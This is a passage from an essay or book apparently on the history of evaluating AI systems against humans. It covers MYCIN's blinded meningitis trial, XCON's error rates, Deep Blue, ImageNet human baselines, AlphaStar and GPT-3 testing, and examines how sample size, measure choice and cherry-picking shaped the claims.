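| Prescriber | Single ratings acceptable (of 80) | Cases accepted by at least five of the eight judges (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism (of 10) |
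|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 57.5% | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 4 | 55% | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |
| *Average of the five faculty members* | *55.5%* | *4.4* | *0.4* |

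MYCIN ranked first or tied for first on every measure, but the ranks of other prescribers depended heavily on which one was used. The treatment actually given tied for fifth by individual ratings and for first by the number of cases in which a majority of judges accepted it. Faculty member 5's prescriptions never missed an organism, yet the judges rated them below the resident's.

A doctor can improve their score on the count of missed organisms by prescribing too much, and one who gave every patient every antibiotic would have a perfect score. The county hospital's doctors gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Yu and colleagues point out that prescribing extra drugs is not always a mistake, because a doctor can stop them once the laboratory reports.

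Five of the seven misses involved one patient, who had tuberculous meningitis. Five prescribers gave that patient either nothing or drugs that do not work against tuberculosis. Only five prescribers missed any case, so each must have missed this one, and the student made the only two errors in the other nine cases. Without this patient, everybody except the student would have had a perfect record.

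The majority count depends heavily on the number of votes required. For one patient with meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four judges. The other four wanted a second drug with it until the laboratory had identified the organism, and rejected MYCIN's choice. A four-to-four split counts as a failure, so one changed vote would have raised MYCIN's score from seven cases to eight.

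### What ten patients can show

With seven successes in ten cases, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, at 95% confidence. With no misses in ten cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Ten cases were too few to demonstrate the program's reliability, though Yu and colleagues wrote that their data did. They also mentioned tests on several hundred other cases, which they said had confirmed the program's competence, but gave no scores for them.

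MYCIN's evaluators acknowledged that the sample was small, and explained that each judge already had 100 prescriptions to rate. They had also deliberately made it unrepresentative. The selection rules required at least one case each of viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis, with no more than three viral cases, and all the patients had to be hard to diagnose. The evaluators argued that randomly selected admissions might have been too alike to test either MYCIN or the doctors properly.

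Choosing cases this way is sensible for a difficult exam, but the resulting 65% does not estimate how often MYCIN would have satisfied specialists on an ordinary ward. The selection may also have favoured MYCIN. Yu and colleagues list among the program's strengths that it never fails to consider a rare disease, and the case that half of the prescribers got wrong was tuberculosis. The doctors might have matched MYCIN on more typical patients.

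MYCIN and the best faculty member differed by two ratings out of 80. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers as a group. Their test used 80 totals, one for each pairing of a judge with a prescriber, and each total covered the same ten patients. The test therefore allowed for disagreement between judges but could not show whether the difference would hold for other patients.

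The judges often disagreed. Reed Letsinger, a graduate student on the project, reanalyzed the data in 1979, and *The Problem of Evaluation* gives the results. Two judges picked at random agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. Judges who approved prescriptions by chance, at the overall rate of 53.5%, would have agreed 50% of the time. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, neither side had a two-thirds majority. Letsinger also found 37 ratings that contradicted other ratings by the same judge, including 15 in which a judge had rejected a prescription identical to the judge's own. Some judges had apparently taken doses into account despite being told to ignore them.

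These ratings are too noisy to rank good specialists against one another, though they can distinguish a specialist from a student. A fair reading is that MYCIN performed about as well as Stanford's faculty on these ten patients.

Letsinger also scored the judges. Most of their own choices matched one of the ten prescriptions, so the other seven judges had in effect already rated them. The judges averaged 70%, and four of the eight scored higher than every prescriber, including MYCIN. A sceptic could have said, correctly, that half of the outside specialists beat the program. However, the judges may have had an advantage, because each was supposed to write down a treatment before turning the page to the ten prescriptions, but nothing stopped them from looking first.

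### Why 65% was better evidence than 75%

MYCIN's developers describe the earlier 75% as the share of cases in which a majority of specialists approved, so the closest match in the meningitis test is 70%, not 65%. Both meningitis figures are lower than 75%, but they make a much stronger case for MYCIN.

MYCIN's score of 75% was hard to interpret without a human baseline, since it would have been poor if specialists scored 95% under the same judges and excellent if they scored 50%. In the meningitis test, which included a baseline, Stanford's faculty won a majority of the judges in 44% of cases on average, and the best of them did so in 50%. The target of 90% had been far beyond what practising specialists could reach, and the developers later conceded that it may have been unrealistic. The share of individual ratings that were acceptable rose with training, from 30% for the student to 45%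 for the resident and 55.5% for the faculty, which is some evidence that the ratings measured medical skill. The drop from 75% does not mean that MYCIN had got worse, because the disease, the patients and the judges had all changed.

The MYCIN team counted the program's advice as correct if it agreed with the experts, even when the experts turned out to be wrong. They had considered judging it by the organism the laboratory eventually found or by whether the patient recovered. They rejected the first because advice can be good even when the cause turns out to be a rare organism no one could have foreseen, and the second because some patients die after the best treatment while others recover after the wrong one. Under the standard they chose, a program could not raise its score by giving better advice than the experts.

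From the three tests they drew rules for evaluating expert systems:

- State the goals of the system, and how to measure success, before building it.
- Decide the minimum acceptable score by measuring human experts under the same standard, which is also what reporting standards of the 2020s ask for.
- Hide from the judges which answers come from the computer.
- Do not rely on testimonials.
- Ask the judges for only two or three things, so that they finish.
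- Keep a library of old cases and run them again after every change, because a new rule can spoil answers that used to be right.

They also divided the development of an expert system into nine steps, from first design to general release. Step four is a formal test of the quality of its decisions. Apart from MYCIN, the main example they could find of a system that had reached this step was PROSPECTOR, from the research institute SRI International. Step five tests whether the intended users will accept the system, and they knew of essentially no formal study of that.

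### Why doctors did not use MYCIN

MYCIN never entered routine use. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* explains why, and the quality of the program's advice was not among the reasons. Two of the project's infectious disease specialists were leaving Stanford just as the program needed rules for other infections. Money for adding those rules was hard to find, and the computer scientists had become more interested in starting again to fix weaknesses in MYCIN's design. *Human Engineering* says the developers might have overcome these problems, since the program worked and a trial on the wards would have taken little extra effort.

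The MYCIN team decided against the trial because they were sure that doctors would reject the program. Most doctors were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics and felt no need for advice. To consult MYCIN, a doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a long series of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results already stored in other Stanford computers. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes or an hour. The team lacked the resources to link MYCIN to the laboratory computers and had no machine reliable enough for a medical service.

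By late 1978 MYCIN's developers had stopped working on it and kept it only for demonstrations and student projects. Yu and colleagues published its best result the following year. Over the next five years a new family of antibiotics changed the treatment of many common infections, and MYCIN's rules soon fell out of date.

For their next system, ONCOCIN, which helped to manage chemotherapy, the team began by studying how information moved through Stanford's cancer clinic. Doctors already filled in a paper form for each patient, and ONCOCIN replaced it with an on-screen version. After half an hour of training, a session took five to seven minutes. The clinic had the system in limited use from May 1981. When the team wrote about ONCOCIN, its evaluations were still under way and it had no published score, but doctors were using it, which they had not done with the team's earlier system.

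### R1's error rate

R1, later renamed XCON, had worse performance figures than MYCIN but lasted far longer. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose the parts of its VAX computers, so almost every order was different. Employees called technical editors checked that each order was complete and worked out how the parts, typically about 90 of them, fitted together. DEC had tried several times to automate the job with ordinary software and failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University showed the company a prototype in April 1979. According to his 1981 article *The Formative Years*, the agreed target was a program that could configure at least 75% of orders correctly by the end of September, and that DEC could easily correct when it went wrong. The program was ready a day and a half before the deadline.

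In October and November 1979, six of DEC's experts checked R1's work on the 50 most recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first, two on the second and about an hour on each of the others. R1 made 12 mistakes. If each fell in a different order, 76% of the orders were free of mistakes. But ten of the mistakes concerned details finer than the human editors ever specified. Counting only the other two, R1 got at least 96% of the orders right. The experts were very impressed and thought R1 likely to do better than people, whose attention wanders. McDermott gives no error rate for the editors, so R1's can't be compared with theirs.

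The program also changed during the test. The experts worked through the orders in groups of ten, and after each group McDermott and a DEC engineer fixed the errors and ran the failed orders again. As with Mac Hack, the score therefore covers a series of slightly different programs.

After the test, people at DEC expected R1 to configure at least 90% of orders correctly before long. But from May to December 1980, the factory staff who checked its output reported problems with about 40% of orders. An engineer sorted the reports by cause into five groups of roughly equal size: errors in R1's database of parts, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the order as typed in, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. If each report concerned a different order, each group accounts for about 8% of orders, and R1's accuracy depends on which groups count as its errors.

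| What counts as a failure | Orders R1 got right, May to December 1980 |
|---|---|
| Any problem report | 60% |
| Reports of a real problem, whoever caused it | 68% |
| Faults in R1's rules or its database | 76% |
| Faults in R1's rules only | 84% |

A technician waiting to assemble a computer cares about the 68%, while a researcher judging the rules cares about the 84%. None of the four figures reaches 90%. McDermott later concluded that R1 had still been very inexperienced, because it had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

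About a fifth of orders arrived with parts missing, and R1 was designed to add them. In July 1980 a factory manager complained about this. The factory assembled whatever it could from the original order while somebody asked the customer about the rest, so even a correct plan for the completed order was no help. McDermott and two colleagues at DEC spent under a month teaching R1 to configure such orders a second time, without the parts that could not yet work.

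R1 stayed in use despite a 40% report rate because an experienced person examined each configuration before the technicians used it, so most errors required only some checking and a form. It also took over a job that DEC badly wanted done.

### Savings and upkeep

By the mid-1980s the figures were much better. Bobrow and colleagues wrote in 1986 that XCON "configures over 97 percent of the orders received" for VAX-11 computers. Read literally, that is the share of orders XCON processed, not the share it got right. *Putting Knowledge to Work*, an article in Time, also reported that XCON configured almost every DEC system. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a page of notes from Middlesex University, gives an accuracy of 95 to 98% over 80,000 orders by 1986 but does not define a correct order. The improvement since 1980 was certainly large, but its size depends on whether these figures leave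 out typing errors and faults in the parts database, as the 84% figure does.

Time and the Middlesex notes put DEC's savings at $25 million a year, but neither explains who calculated the figure or how. Spread over 80,000 orders in six or seven years, the savings come to roughly $2,000 an order, or less if the number of orders grew. That is plausible for large machines. Bobrow and colleagues give no total but explain where the savings came from. Customers paid only once their computers worked, so a missing part delayed payment for the whole system.

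McDermott's group needed less than one person-year to get R1 ready for DEC to start using. Turning it into the XCON of 1986 took more than 50 person-years, and the number of rules grew from about 750 to about 3,500. According to Bobrow and colleagues, about half of the added rules refined what the program already did. The rest covered new types of computer and new duties, such as planning where the cabinets would stand in a room.

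Stephen Polit, who worked on AI at DEC, thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of any expert system. He recalls in *R1 And Beyond* that the employees who inherited XCON did not know the language it was written in, and needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it. DEC later set up a 14-week training course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Even at $200,000 per person-year, however, 50 person-years would have cost $10 million, well under one year of the claimed savings.

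DEC still nearly cancelled the project three times. Bobrow and colleagues blame the word "expert", which led people to expect a finished specialist while the prototype was still making mistakes. McDermott had worried in 1981 that many of R1's supporters did not realise it would always make some errors, as human experts do.

### Promoters, critics and abandoned systems

The best-known promoter of expert systems was Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, whose book *The Fifth Generation* predicted machines that would apply knowledge to medical diagnosis, product design, management and education. In the late 1990s, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart returned to the argument in their paper *From Socrates to Expert Systems*. They granted that programs such as MYCIN performed impressively in their narrow areas. But they argued that in every field a program could beat beginners and be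 useful, yet could not rival the experts who had supplied its rules.

One of their examples is a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM. Feigenbaum had written that by 1961 it "played championship checkers". Samuel told an interviewer that it had once beaten a state champion, who then won six games against it by mail. One win and six losses is a score of 14%, which by the Elo formula would put the program about 310 points below the champion. Feigenbaum's claim presented a single win as the program's usual level of play, much as had happened with the early chess programs.

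The brothers' own generalisation does not fit the MYCIN test so well. MYCIN's rules came largely from Stanford specialists, and it scored at least as well as five of them on those ten cases. The brothers' defenders could reply that half of the outside judges did better than MYCIN.

The critics also called expert systems brittle, meaning that they could fail badly on cases just outside those their rules covered. Bobrow and colleagues, who were building such systems themselves, agreed on the cause. MYCIN had no model of the body or of how a disease produces symptoms, only rules that linked diseases to symptoms, and such rules often did not state where they stopped applying. A test made up of cases the rules cover, like the ten meningitis patients, cannot reveal this weakness. In *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the published version of a 1984 conference panel,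 Drew McDermott of Yale University (not the John McDermott of R1) described a "deep unease" among people who had worked in AI for more than about four years, despite the commercial boom.

For several years, according to Time, XCON was the only expert system in commercial use by which other companies could judge the technology. They were judging from a single, unusually good example. *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) gives the best count of what became of other early commercial systems. Most fell into disuse or were abandoned between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive.

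With a survival rate of one third, both sides can easily find examples. If each system independently had a one-in-three chance of lasting, a company that built five would have an 87% chance of at least one lasting success to show visitors, and a more than 99% chance of at least one failure.

Gill found that companies abandoned systems mainly because users did not accept them, developers left, handing them over to a maintenance team proved difficult, or the company's priorities changed, rather than because the systems had failed technically or lost money. MYCIN had met most of these problems by 1978, and DEC avoided the handover problem by training its own staff. The number of abandoned systems is therefore weak evidence about what the programs could do, and high test scores had likewise been weak evidence that anyone would use them.

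Spending on expert systems tracked how much they were used. Forecasters had predicted a $4 billion market, but by Gill's account the actual market was about a tenth of that size. Many companies nevertheless remained enthusiastic and kept building the systems. In Britain, *The use of expert systems in business transformation* surveyed organisations and found that they made very little use of the technology, and that those with expert systems often used them for routine work.

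## Claims to have beaten humans, 1996 to 2019

The MYCIN team compared its program with nine other prescribers, but most of the rankings still depended on the measure. From the late 1990s, researchers made the bolder claim that several systems were better than humans at a task. The strength of such a claim depends on which people took part, what they had to do and how many times they did it. In chess, the human side was one man, the world champion. In image recognition, it was two people labelling photographs, and in the computer game StarCraft II, it was two professional players.

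### Deep Blue against Kasparov

Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played two six-game matches against IBM's computer Deep Blue. In Philadelphia in February 1996, Deep Blue won the opening game, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning champion under tournament conditions, but Kasparov won the match 4–2. In New York in May 1997, Deep Blue won the rematch 3.5–2.5, with two wins, one loss and three draws.

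Kasparov played a different machine in each match. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a paper by the machine's builders, reports that the 1996 version had 216 special-purpose chess chips. The 1997 version had 480 faster chips and a redesigned method of judging positions, which had taken up most of the team's time between the matches. The full 1996 machine played only six games under tournament conditions, all against Kasparov, and the paper lists no such games for the full 1997 machine except those against him.

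Deep Blue scored 58.3% of the points against Kasparov in 1997. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a rating advantage of 400 × log10(3.5/2.5), or about 58 points. The official conversion table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), gives 57. Kasparov was rated 2820, so Deep Blue's performance rating was about 2880, close to Berliner's trend line for 1998.

Luck can have a large effect on the result of a six-game match. Deep Blue's results had a standard deviation of 0.38 points per game, so its long-run score against Kasparov could have been anywhere from about 28% to 88%, at roughly 95% confidence. That range corresponds to a rating between 160 points below Kasparov's and 350 points above it. If five games in twelve end in draws, as they did over these two matches, a machine exactly as strong as Kasparov would win a six-game match about 40% of the time. A machine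 no better than the 1996 score suggested would still win about 7% of the time.

The 1996 result was equally weak evidence. By the same calculation, Deep Blue could have been up to 115 rating points stronger than Kasparov, even though it lost 4–2. Most experts still expected Kasparov to score at least four points in the rematch, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997).

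| Record used | Deep Blue's score | Implied rating gap to Kasparov |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 match | 2 out of 6 | 120 below |
| 1997 match | 3.5 out of 6 | 58 above |
| Both matches | 5.5 out of 12 | 29 below |
| 1997 match, if Kasparov had drawn game 2 | 3 out of 6 | Level |
| 1997 match, if he had also won game 4 | 2.5 out of 6 | 58 below |

The last two rows come from analysis after the games. Kasparov resigned game 2 in a position that analysts soon found he could have drawn, and he missed at least one win in game 4. Schaeffer and Plaat, two computer scientists who work on game-playing programs, believed that he had played the better chess but failed to take his chances. Deep Blue had also missed a draw, in game 1. If games 1, 2 and 4 had ended as the analysts thought they should, the match would have finished 3–3. This recalculation is unreliable, though, because Kasparov said that game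 2 had ruined his concentration for the games that followed.

Schaeffer and Plaat wrote that no one could conclude that a computer was now better than the best human, "at least not yet". Deep Blue had shown that it could compete with Kasparov, but it had not played the other top grandmasters. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that the style of Anatoly Karpov, for example, might give it trouble. Unlike a match against one person, a rating earned against many opponents averages out such differences in style.

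The conditions also favoured the machine. Hitech's opponents in the 1980s had collected and studied its games. Kasparov had no games by the new Deep Blue to study, while IBM's team could study games from his whole career. He prepared for something like a commercial chess program and chose openings he rarely played, hoping to confuse the computer. He lost the last game in 19 moves after a mistake in one of those openings. IBM also organised the match.

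Kasparov demanded a ten-game rematch under an independent organiser, with the records of ten Deep Blue games provided in advance. IBM declined and dismantled the machine. Better conditions would have helped, but ten games would probably not have settled which player was stronger, since either side would have needed about 7.5 points to rule out equal strength. At Deep Blue's 1997 scoring rate, ruling it out would have taken about 80 games.

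People also disagreed about what a win would prove beyond chess. According to Hoekenga's *Mind over Machine* (2007), Kasparov said in 1989 that a computer able to beat the world champion could also write the best plays. Hubert Dreyfus said on television the day after the 1997 match that it had "no significance at all" for whether computers would become intelligent like people. Dreyfus was closer to the truth about Deep Blue, which could only play chess, and playing more games would not have changed that.

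### What later chess engines settled

For several years after 1997 the best programs and the best players were about level. World champion Vladimir Kramnik drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and in 2003 Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior and 2–2 with another version of Fritz. Over those 18 games the humans and the programs scored nine points each.

Machines then quickly pulled ahead. In 2005 Hydra beat Michael Adams, ranked seventh in the world, by 5.5 to 0.5, which implies a rating gap of more than 400 points. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2. Kasparov had beaten a machine by the same score in 1996, and on its own the 2006 result would have been equally weak evidence. It was convincing because it agreed with machines' results against many other players.

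Chess engines now play the best humans at a handicap. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that a version of Leela Chess Zero, playing without one of its knights, beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, 14–2 in fast online games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) records that in March 2026 another version, playing without its queen while its opponents gave up only a knight, had a performance rating of about 2580 on FIDE's scale for fast chess. The grandmaster Jeffery Xiong eventually beat it 20–14 and won the prize, despite losing the first day, after all the other grandmasters and international masters who tried had failed.

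These results depend on speed. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who had helped IBM prepare Deep Blue, played Leela with an extra knight but at slow tournament speed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives his rating as 2473, far below Nakamura's. Yet he led 4–3 with one game to go, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman reported in the thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). Without a handicap, humans can no longer compete with engines at either speed.

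### The human baseline for ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. From 2010 its creators ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, including more than 120 breeds of dog. Each of the 100,000 test photographs had one official label, and a program could make five guesses about each. Top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five guesses matches the label. It resembles a best-of-5 score, except that the five guesses must differ and nobody has to pick out the right one.

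The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when a deep neural network won for the first time, and to 6.7% in 2014, when Google's GoogLeNet won. The organisers also tested people. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes the web page they used, which showed one photograph beside a list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each. Untrained people found the task extremely hard, so the organisers relied on two people who practised first.

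| Human baseline | Practice photographs | Test photographs | Human top-5 error | GoogLeNet's error on the same photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 500 | 1,500 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Annotator 2 | 100 | 258 | 12.0% | 5.8% |
| Both, counting a photograph as correct if either was right | 500 and 100 | 204 | 2.4% | 4.9% |

The widely quoted figure of about 5% for human error is therefore one person's score. That person would have needed about 25 hours to take the test at roughly a photograph a minute. Quoting annotator 2 instead would have supported a claim in 2014 that GoogLeNet made half as many errors as a human, while combining the two annotators would have supported a claim that it made twice as many.

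Only annotator 1 was right on 72 of the 1,500 photographs, and only GoogLeNet was right on 46, a difference the organisers found statistically significant. This is good evidence that annotator 1 would beat GoogLeNet on similar photographs, but it is not evidence about how other people would do. The gap between the two annotators was four times the gap between annotator 1 and the network. MYCIN's blinded comparison had the opposite weakness, with eight human prescribers but only ten patients.

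About 37% of annotator 1's mistakes came from confusing similar categories, such as kinds of animal, and another 24% from not realising that the right category was on the list, so many of the human errors had little to do with eyesight. Without the second kind of mistake, the annotator's error rate would have been about 3.9%. GoogLeNet had more trouble than the humans did with small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, and with photographs altered with a colour filter.

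In early 2015 a Microsoft team reported a top-5 error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* and called it the first published case of a program surpassing humans on this contest. This was 0.16 percentage points lower than annotator 1's error. But annotator 1 was tested on only 1,500 photographs, so their true error could have been anywhere from about 4.0% to 6.2%, and the two were statistically tied. The team also wrote that the result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general. By 2020 the best networks had errors below 2%, and the choice of annotator no longer affected whether machines or humans ranked higher on this test.

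ImageNet's labels also limit the comparison. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports experiments in which people chose some other label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of the photographs. Many of these photographs show several objects or fit overlapping categories. The contest therefore partly measures how well humans and programs guess which of several reasonable labels ImageNet's makers attached.

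### Average and worst-case accuracy in image recognition

The Microsoft network had an average error of about 5% but missed 49% of the photographs of letter openers. For each category, the ImageNet organisers took the best result of any entry from 2012 to 2014, a best-of-k score that favours the programs. Even so, accuracy ranged from 100% in 121 categories to 59% in the worst, with an average of 94.6%. Programs did best on animals such as the red fox and worst on metal or see-through objects such as hooks and water bottles.

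Networks also scored lower on new photographs. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and three colleagues collected a fresh test set, following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. The accuracy of existing networks, now measured with a single guess per photograph, dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, though their ranking hardly changed. The drop depended heavily on which photographs the researchers kept, and it disappeared when they chose the ones whose labels people had agreed on most often. Still, in a 2020 follow-up study, five trained people did equally well on both sets, while every network did worse on the new one. Only the newest networks in that study matched the best of the five people, five years after the first claim to have surpassed humans.

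In a much harder test, an opponent can alter the photographs. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues at Google started with a picture of a panda that GoogLeNet had labelled correctly with 58% confidence. They changed every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice, in the direction that would most mislead the network. GoogLeNet then labelled the picture a gibbon with 99% confidence.

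Worst-case accuracy is the share of photographs that a program labels correctly under every permitted alteration. It resembles all-of-k with an enormous k, except that an opponent looks for the attempt that will fail. For ordinary networks of the 2010s, it was close to zero under strong attacks. An enthusiast could therefore report 95% accuracy and a sceptic 0% for the same network and photographs. The average is the better guide for sorting holiday pictures, since nobody is trying to fool the program, but the worst case matters more for a filter that blocks banned images, because people will look for ways past it.

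Researchers also built difficult test sets out of photographs that networks had got wrong. This method selects mislabelled photographs as well as hard ones, because a network that recognises the object correctly is marked wrong if the label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the photographs in one such set, ImageNet-Hard, have wrong labels. Part of that estimate rests on a single volunteer, who checked 200 of the photographs, and correcting for the volunteer's own mistakes raises it to 44%. With 36% of the labels wrong, a program that named every object correctly would score only about 64%, so as of November 2026 low scores on this set are partly due to bad labels.

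### AlphaStar's speed of action

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, so giving orders faster is an advantage. In January 2019 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaStar, a program that had played two professionals, Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa). AlphaStar won 10 of its 11 games against them.

According to the report *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, all the games used one map and one of the game's three factions, and AlphaStar had a 350-millisecond delay between seeing something and acting on it. It averaged 280 actions per minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, so by that measure it won despite being slower than both opponents.

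Many StarCraft players objected that average actions per minute was the wrong statistic. A few seconds of fast, precise control decide battles, and a player who makes 15 actions a second for ten seconds and 2.6 a second for the other fifty still averages 280 a minute. Human totals also include many repeated key presses that have no effect on the game. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note to its chart saying that TLO's figure was high because of rapid-fire keys and that AlphaStar's useful actions sometimes came in faster bursts than either player's. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* argues that speed was probably the main reason for the wins, but that a fair comparison would also have to account for mouse accuracy and which actions took place in combat.

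The program's view of the game was another advantage. A human sees one part of the map at a time and has to move the camera. In its ten wins, AlphaStar read a list of units directly from the game, without a camera (DeepMind, 2019). DeepMind replied that the program switched its attention between areas about 30 times a minute, much as the professionals did. In a passage reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, the team credited the wins to better decisions rather than to clicking speed, reaction time or the direct view.

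AlphaStar's one loss came in a live game against MaNa, with a newer version that, unlike the earlier ones, had to use a camera. The 10–1 score therefore combines two test set-ups. Ten wins out of ten are consistent with a true success rate as low as 74% against these two opponents, one of whom did not normally play the faction he used. A single loss is consistent with a success rate as high as 95%. The loss showed that the camera version could be beaten, but not that the camera was the cause.

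*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, published in October 2019, describes a version of DeepMind's program that played under stricter conditions. The program now had to move a camera and was subject to delays, and a tighter limit kept its peak rate of action well below that of human players. The team argued that the game was designed for players with human limits on speed, so removing those limits changes the game. This version played all three factions, on the public European server instead of in an exhibition. It reached the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players, roughly the best 135, but could not beat the very best, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*. This rank sounded less impressive than the earlier version's 10–1 record against professionals, but the program earned it under harder conditions and against many more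 opponents.

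## Language models from GPT-3 to GPT-4: examples, repeated attempts and sudden jumps, 2020 to 2023

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word. It continues whatever text a user gives it, called the prompt. DeepMind had to arrange matches to show what AlphaStar could do, but anyone with access to a language model could produce evidence in a minute by typing a prompt and copying the reply. People posted brilliant continuations to praise GPT-3 and absurd ones to criticize it.

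### Six published failures and 157 tests

In August 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published six of GPT-3's failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review. One prompt describes a thirsty person with a bad cold who accidentally adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, someone has to get a dining table through a doorway that is too narrow, and GPT-3 had them saw off the top half of the door. Marcus and Davis concluded that nobody could really trust what GPT-3 wrote.

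Marcus and Davis (2020) also put their full record online, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. It lists 157 tests, of which they marked 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. The six examples in their article were all failures, although the full record had slightly more successes than failures.

The 45% success rate is not a fair summary either, and Marcus and Davis called their totals "essentially meaningless". They wrote the prompts to be difficult, tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game running on a version of GPT-3, and dropped every prompt that got a reasonable answer, without counting them. If they dropped as many prompts as they kept, and GPT-3 would have answered all the dropped ones reasonably, its success rate on the original set would have been 73%. The game was also a poor substitute for GPT-3 because the first reply in one of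 its modes came from the older and weaker GPT-2, according to a 2020 thread on the forum LessWrong, *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*

OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests for them, nearly all at two temperature settings. At zero, GPT-3 always outputs the word to which it assigns the highest probability, while at 0.7, the setting Summers-Stay preferred, the choice is partly random. Of the first 22 different prompts on the list, which mostly concern biology and everyday physics, GPT-3 succeeded on 14 at temperature zero. At 0.7, it succeeded on only two of the 21 that Summers-Stay ran.

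GPT-3 had succeeded on two of the six published failures at the other setting. One was the table problem, where the unpublished run had the host take the table apart. The second was a story in which somebody stirs lemonade with a cigarette. The published version turned to the founding of a cremation association, while in the unpublished one the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass.

### Rewording and resampling

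Marcus and Davis expected GPT-3's defenders to reply that a reworded prompt would get the right answer, so they tested one. They rewrote the juice prompt to explain that the task was to identify dangerous mixtures, and offered two options, dangerous or safe. GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". But they objected that a user can't know in advance which wording will work.

The defenders thought this missed the point. Arram Sabeti, an early user, argued in *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* that a failure proves only that the prompt did not work. On this view, sampling can show that a model has an ability, if the model could not have guessed or copied the answer, but cannot show that the ability is absent. They had good grounds for this view. For instance, GPT-3's arithmetic improved a great deal when users put commas in long numbers.

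Taken strictly, though, the argument means that no failure can disprove a claim about what a model can do, because somebody can always propose another wording. It also ignores the role of the person choosing among the answers. A model that guesses at random between "dangerous" and "safe" has a 97% chance of being right at least once in five rewordings. To stop at the right answer, the person has to know it already, and a rewording may contain part of it.

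In the LessWrong thread, one user set up a conversation with Stephen Hawking and asked questions that GPT-2 had failed. "Hawking" said that three plates with one cookie each held eight cookies. GPT-3 then also wrote the user's next line, which gave the correct number, and the user took this as evidence that the model knew more than its answer had shown. Another user prompted GPT-3 with an invented logic puzzle about "blargs" and "schminkies" and admired the first reply. Several further attempts produced nonsense. The user still concluded that GPT-3 was "perfectly capable of sophisticated logic", an existence claim based on one generously marked success in several attempts.

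Searching for failures has the same weakness. If a model answers 90% of a critic's prompts correctly, the critic has a 96% chance of finding at least one failure in 30 tries. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) described his examples as somewhat cherry-picked for failure and mentioned leaving out about ten correct answers to one story. Testers can avoid both problems by settling the wording on one set of questions and then measuring the success rate on another.

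### Retesting only the failures

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander ran Marcus's old examples through a newer version of GPT-3 and reported the results in *My Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, the new model got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly they were marked. Of the six from MIT Technology Review, it got four right and earned half a point for a fifth. Alexander also tried similar prompts, to check that OpenAI had not simply trained the model on Marcus's examples. He concluded that, in general, critics find prompts that a model fails, the next model gets them right, and the critics find others.

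Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, replied by rerunning the whole set. The new model succeeded on 40 of 80 prompts, or 50%, against 45% two years earlier. They pointed out that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. For example, GPT-3 had once correctly counted the frogs on a log after two left and three joined, but now got it wrong.

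They were right about the method. If GPT-3 had not changed and had a 45% chance of success on every prompt, Alexander would have expected 2.7 successes from the six prompts that had failed before, and would have seen four or more about a quarter of the time. Two of the four that he counted as fixed, the table and the cigarette, had already succeeded at the other setting in 2020.

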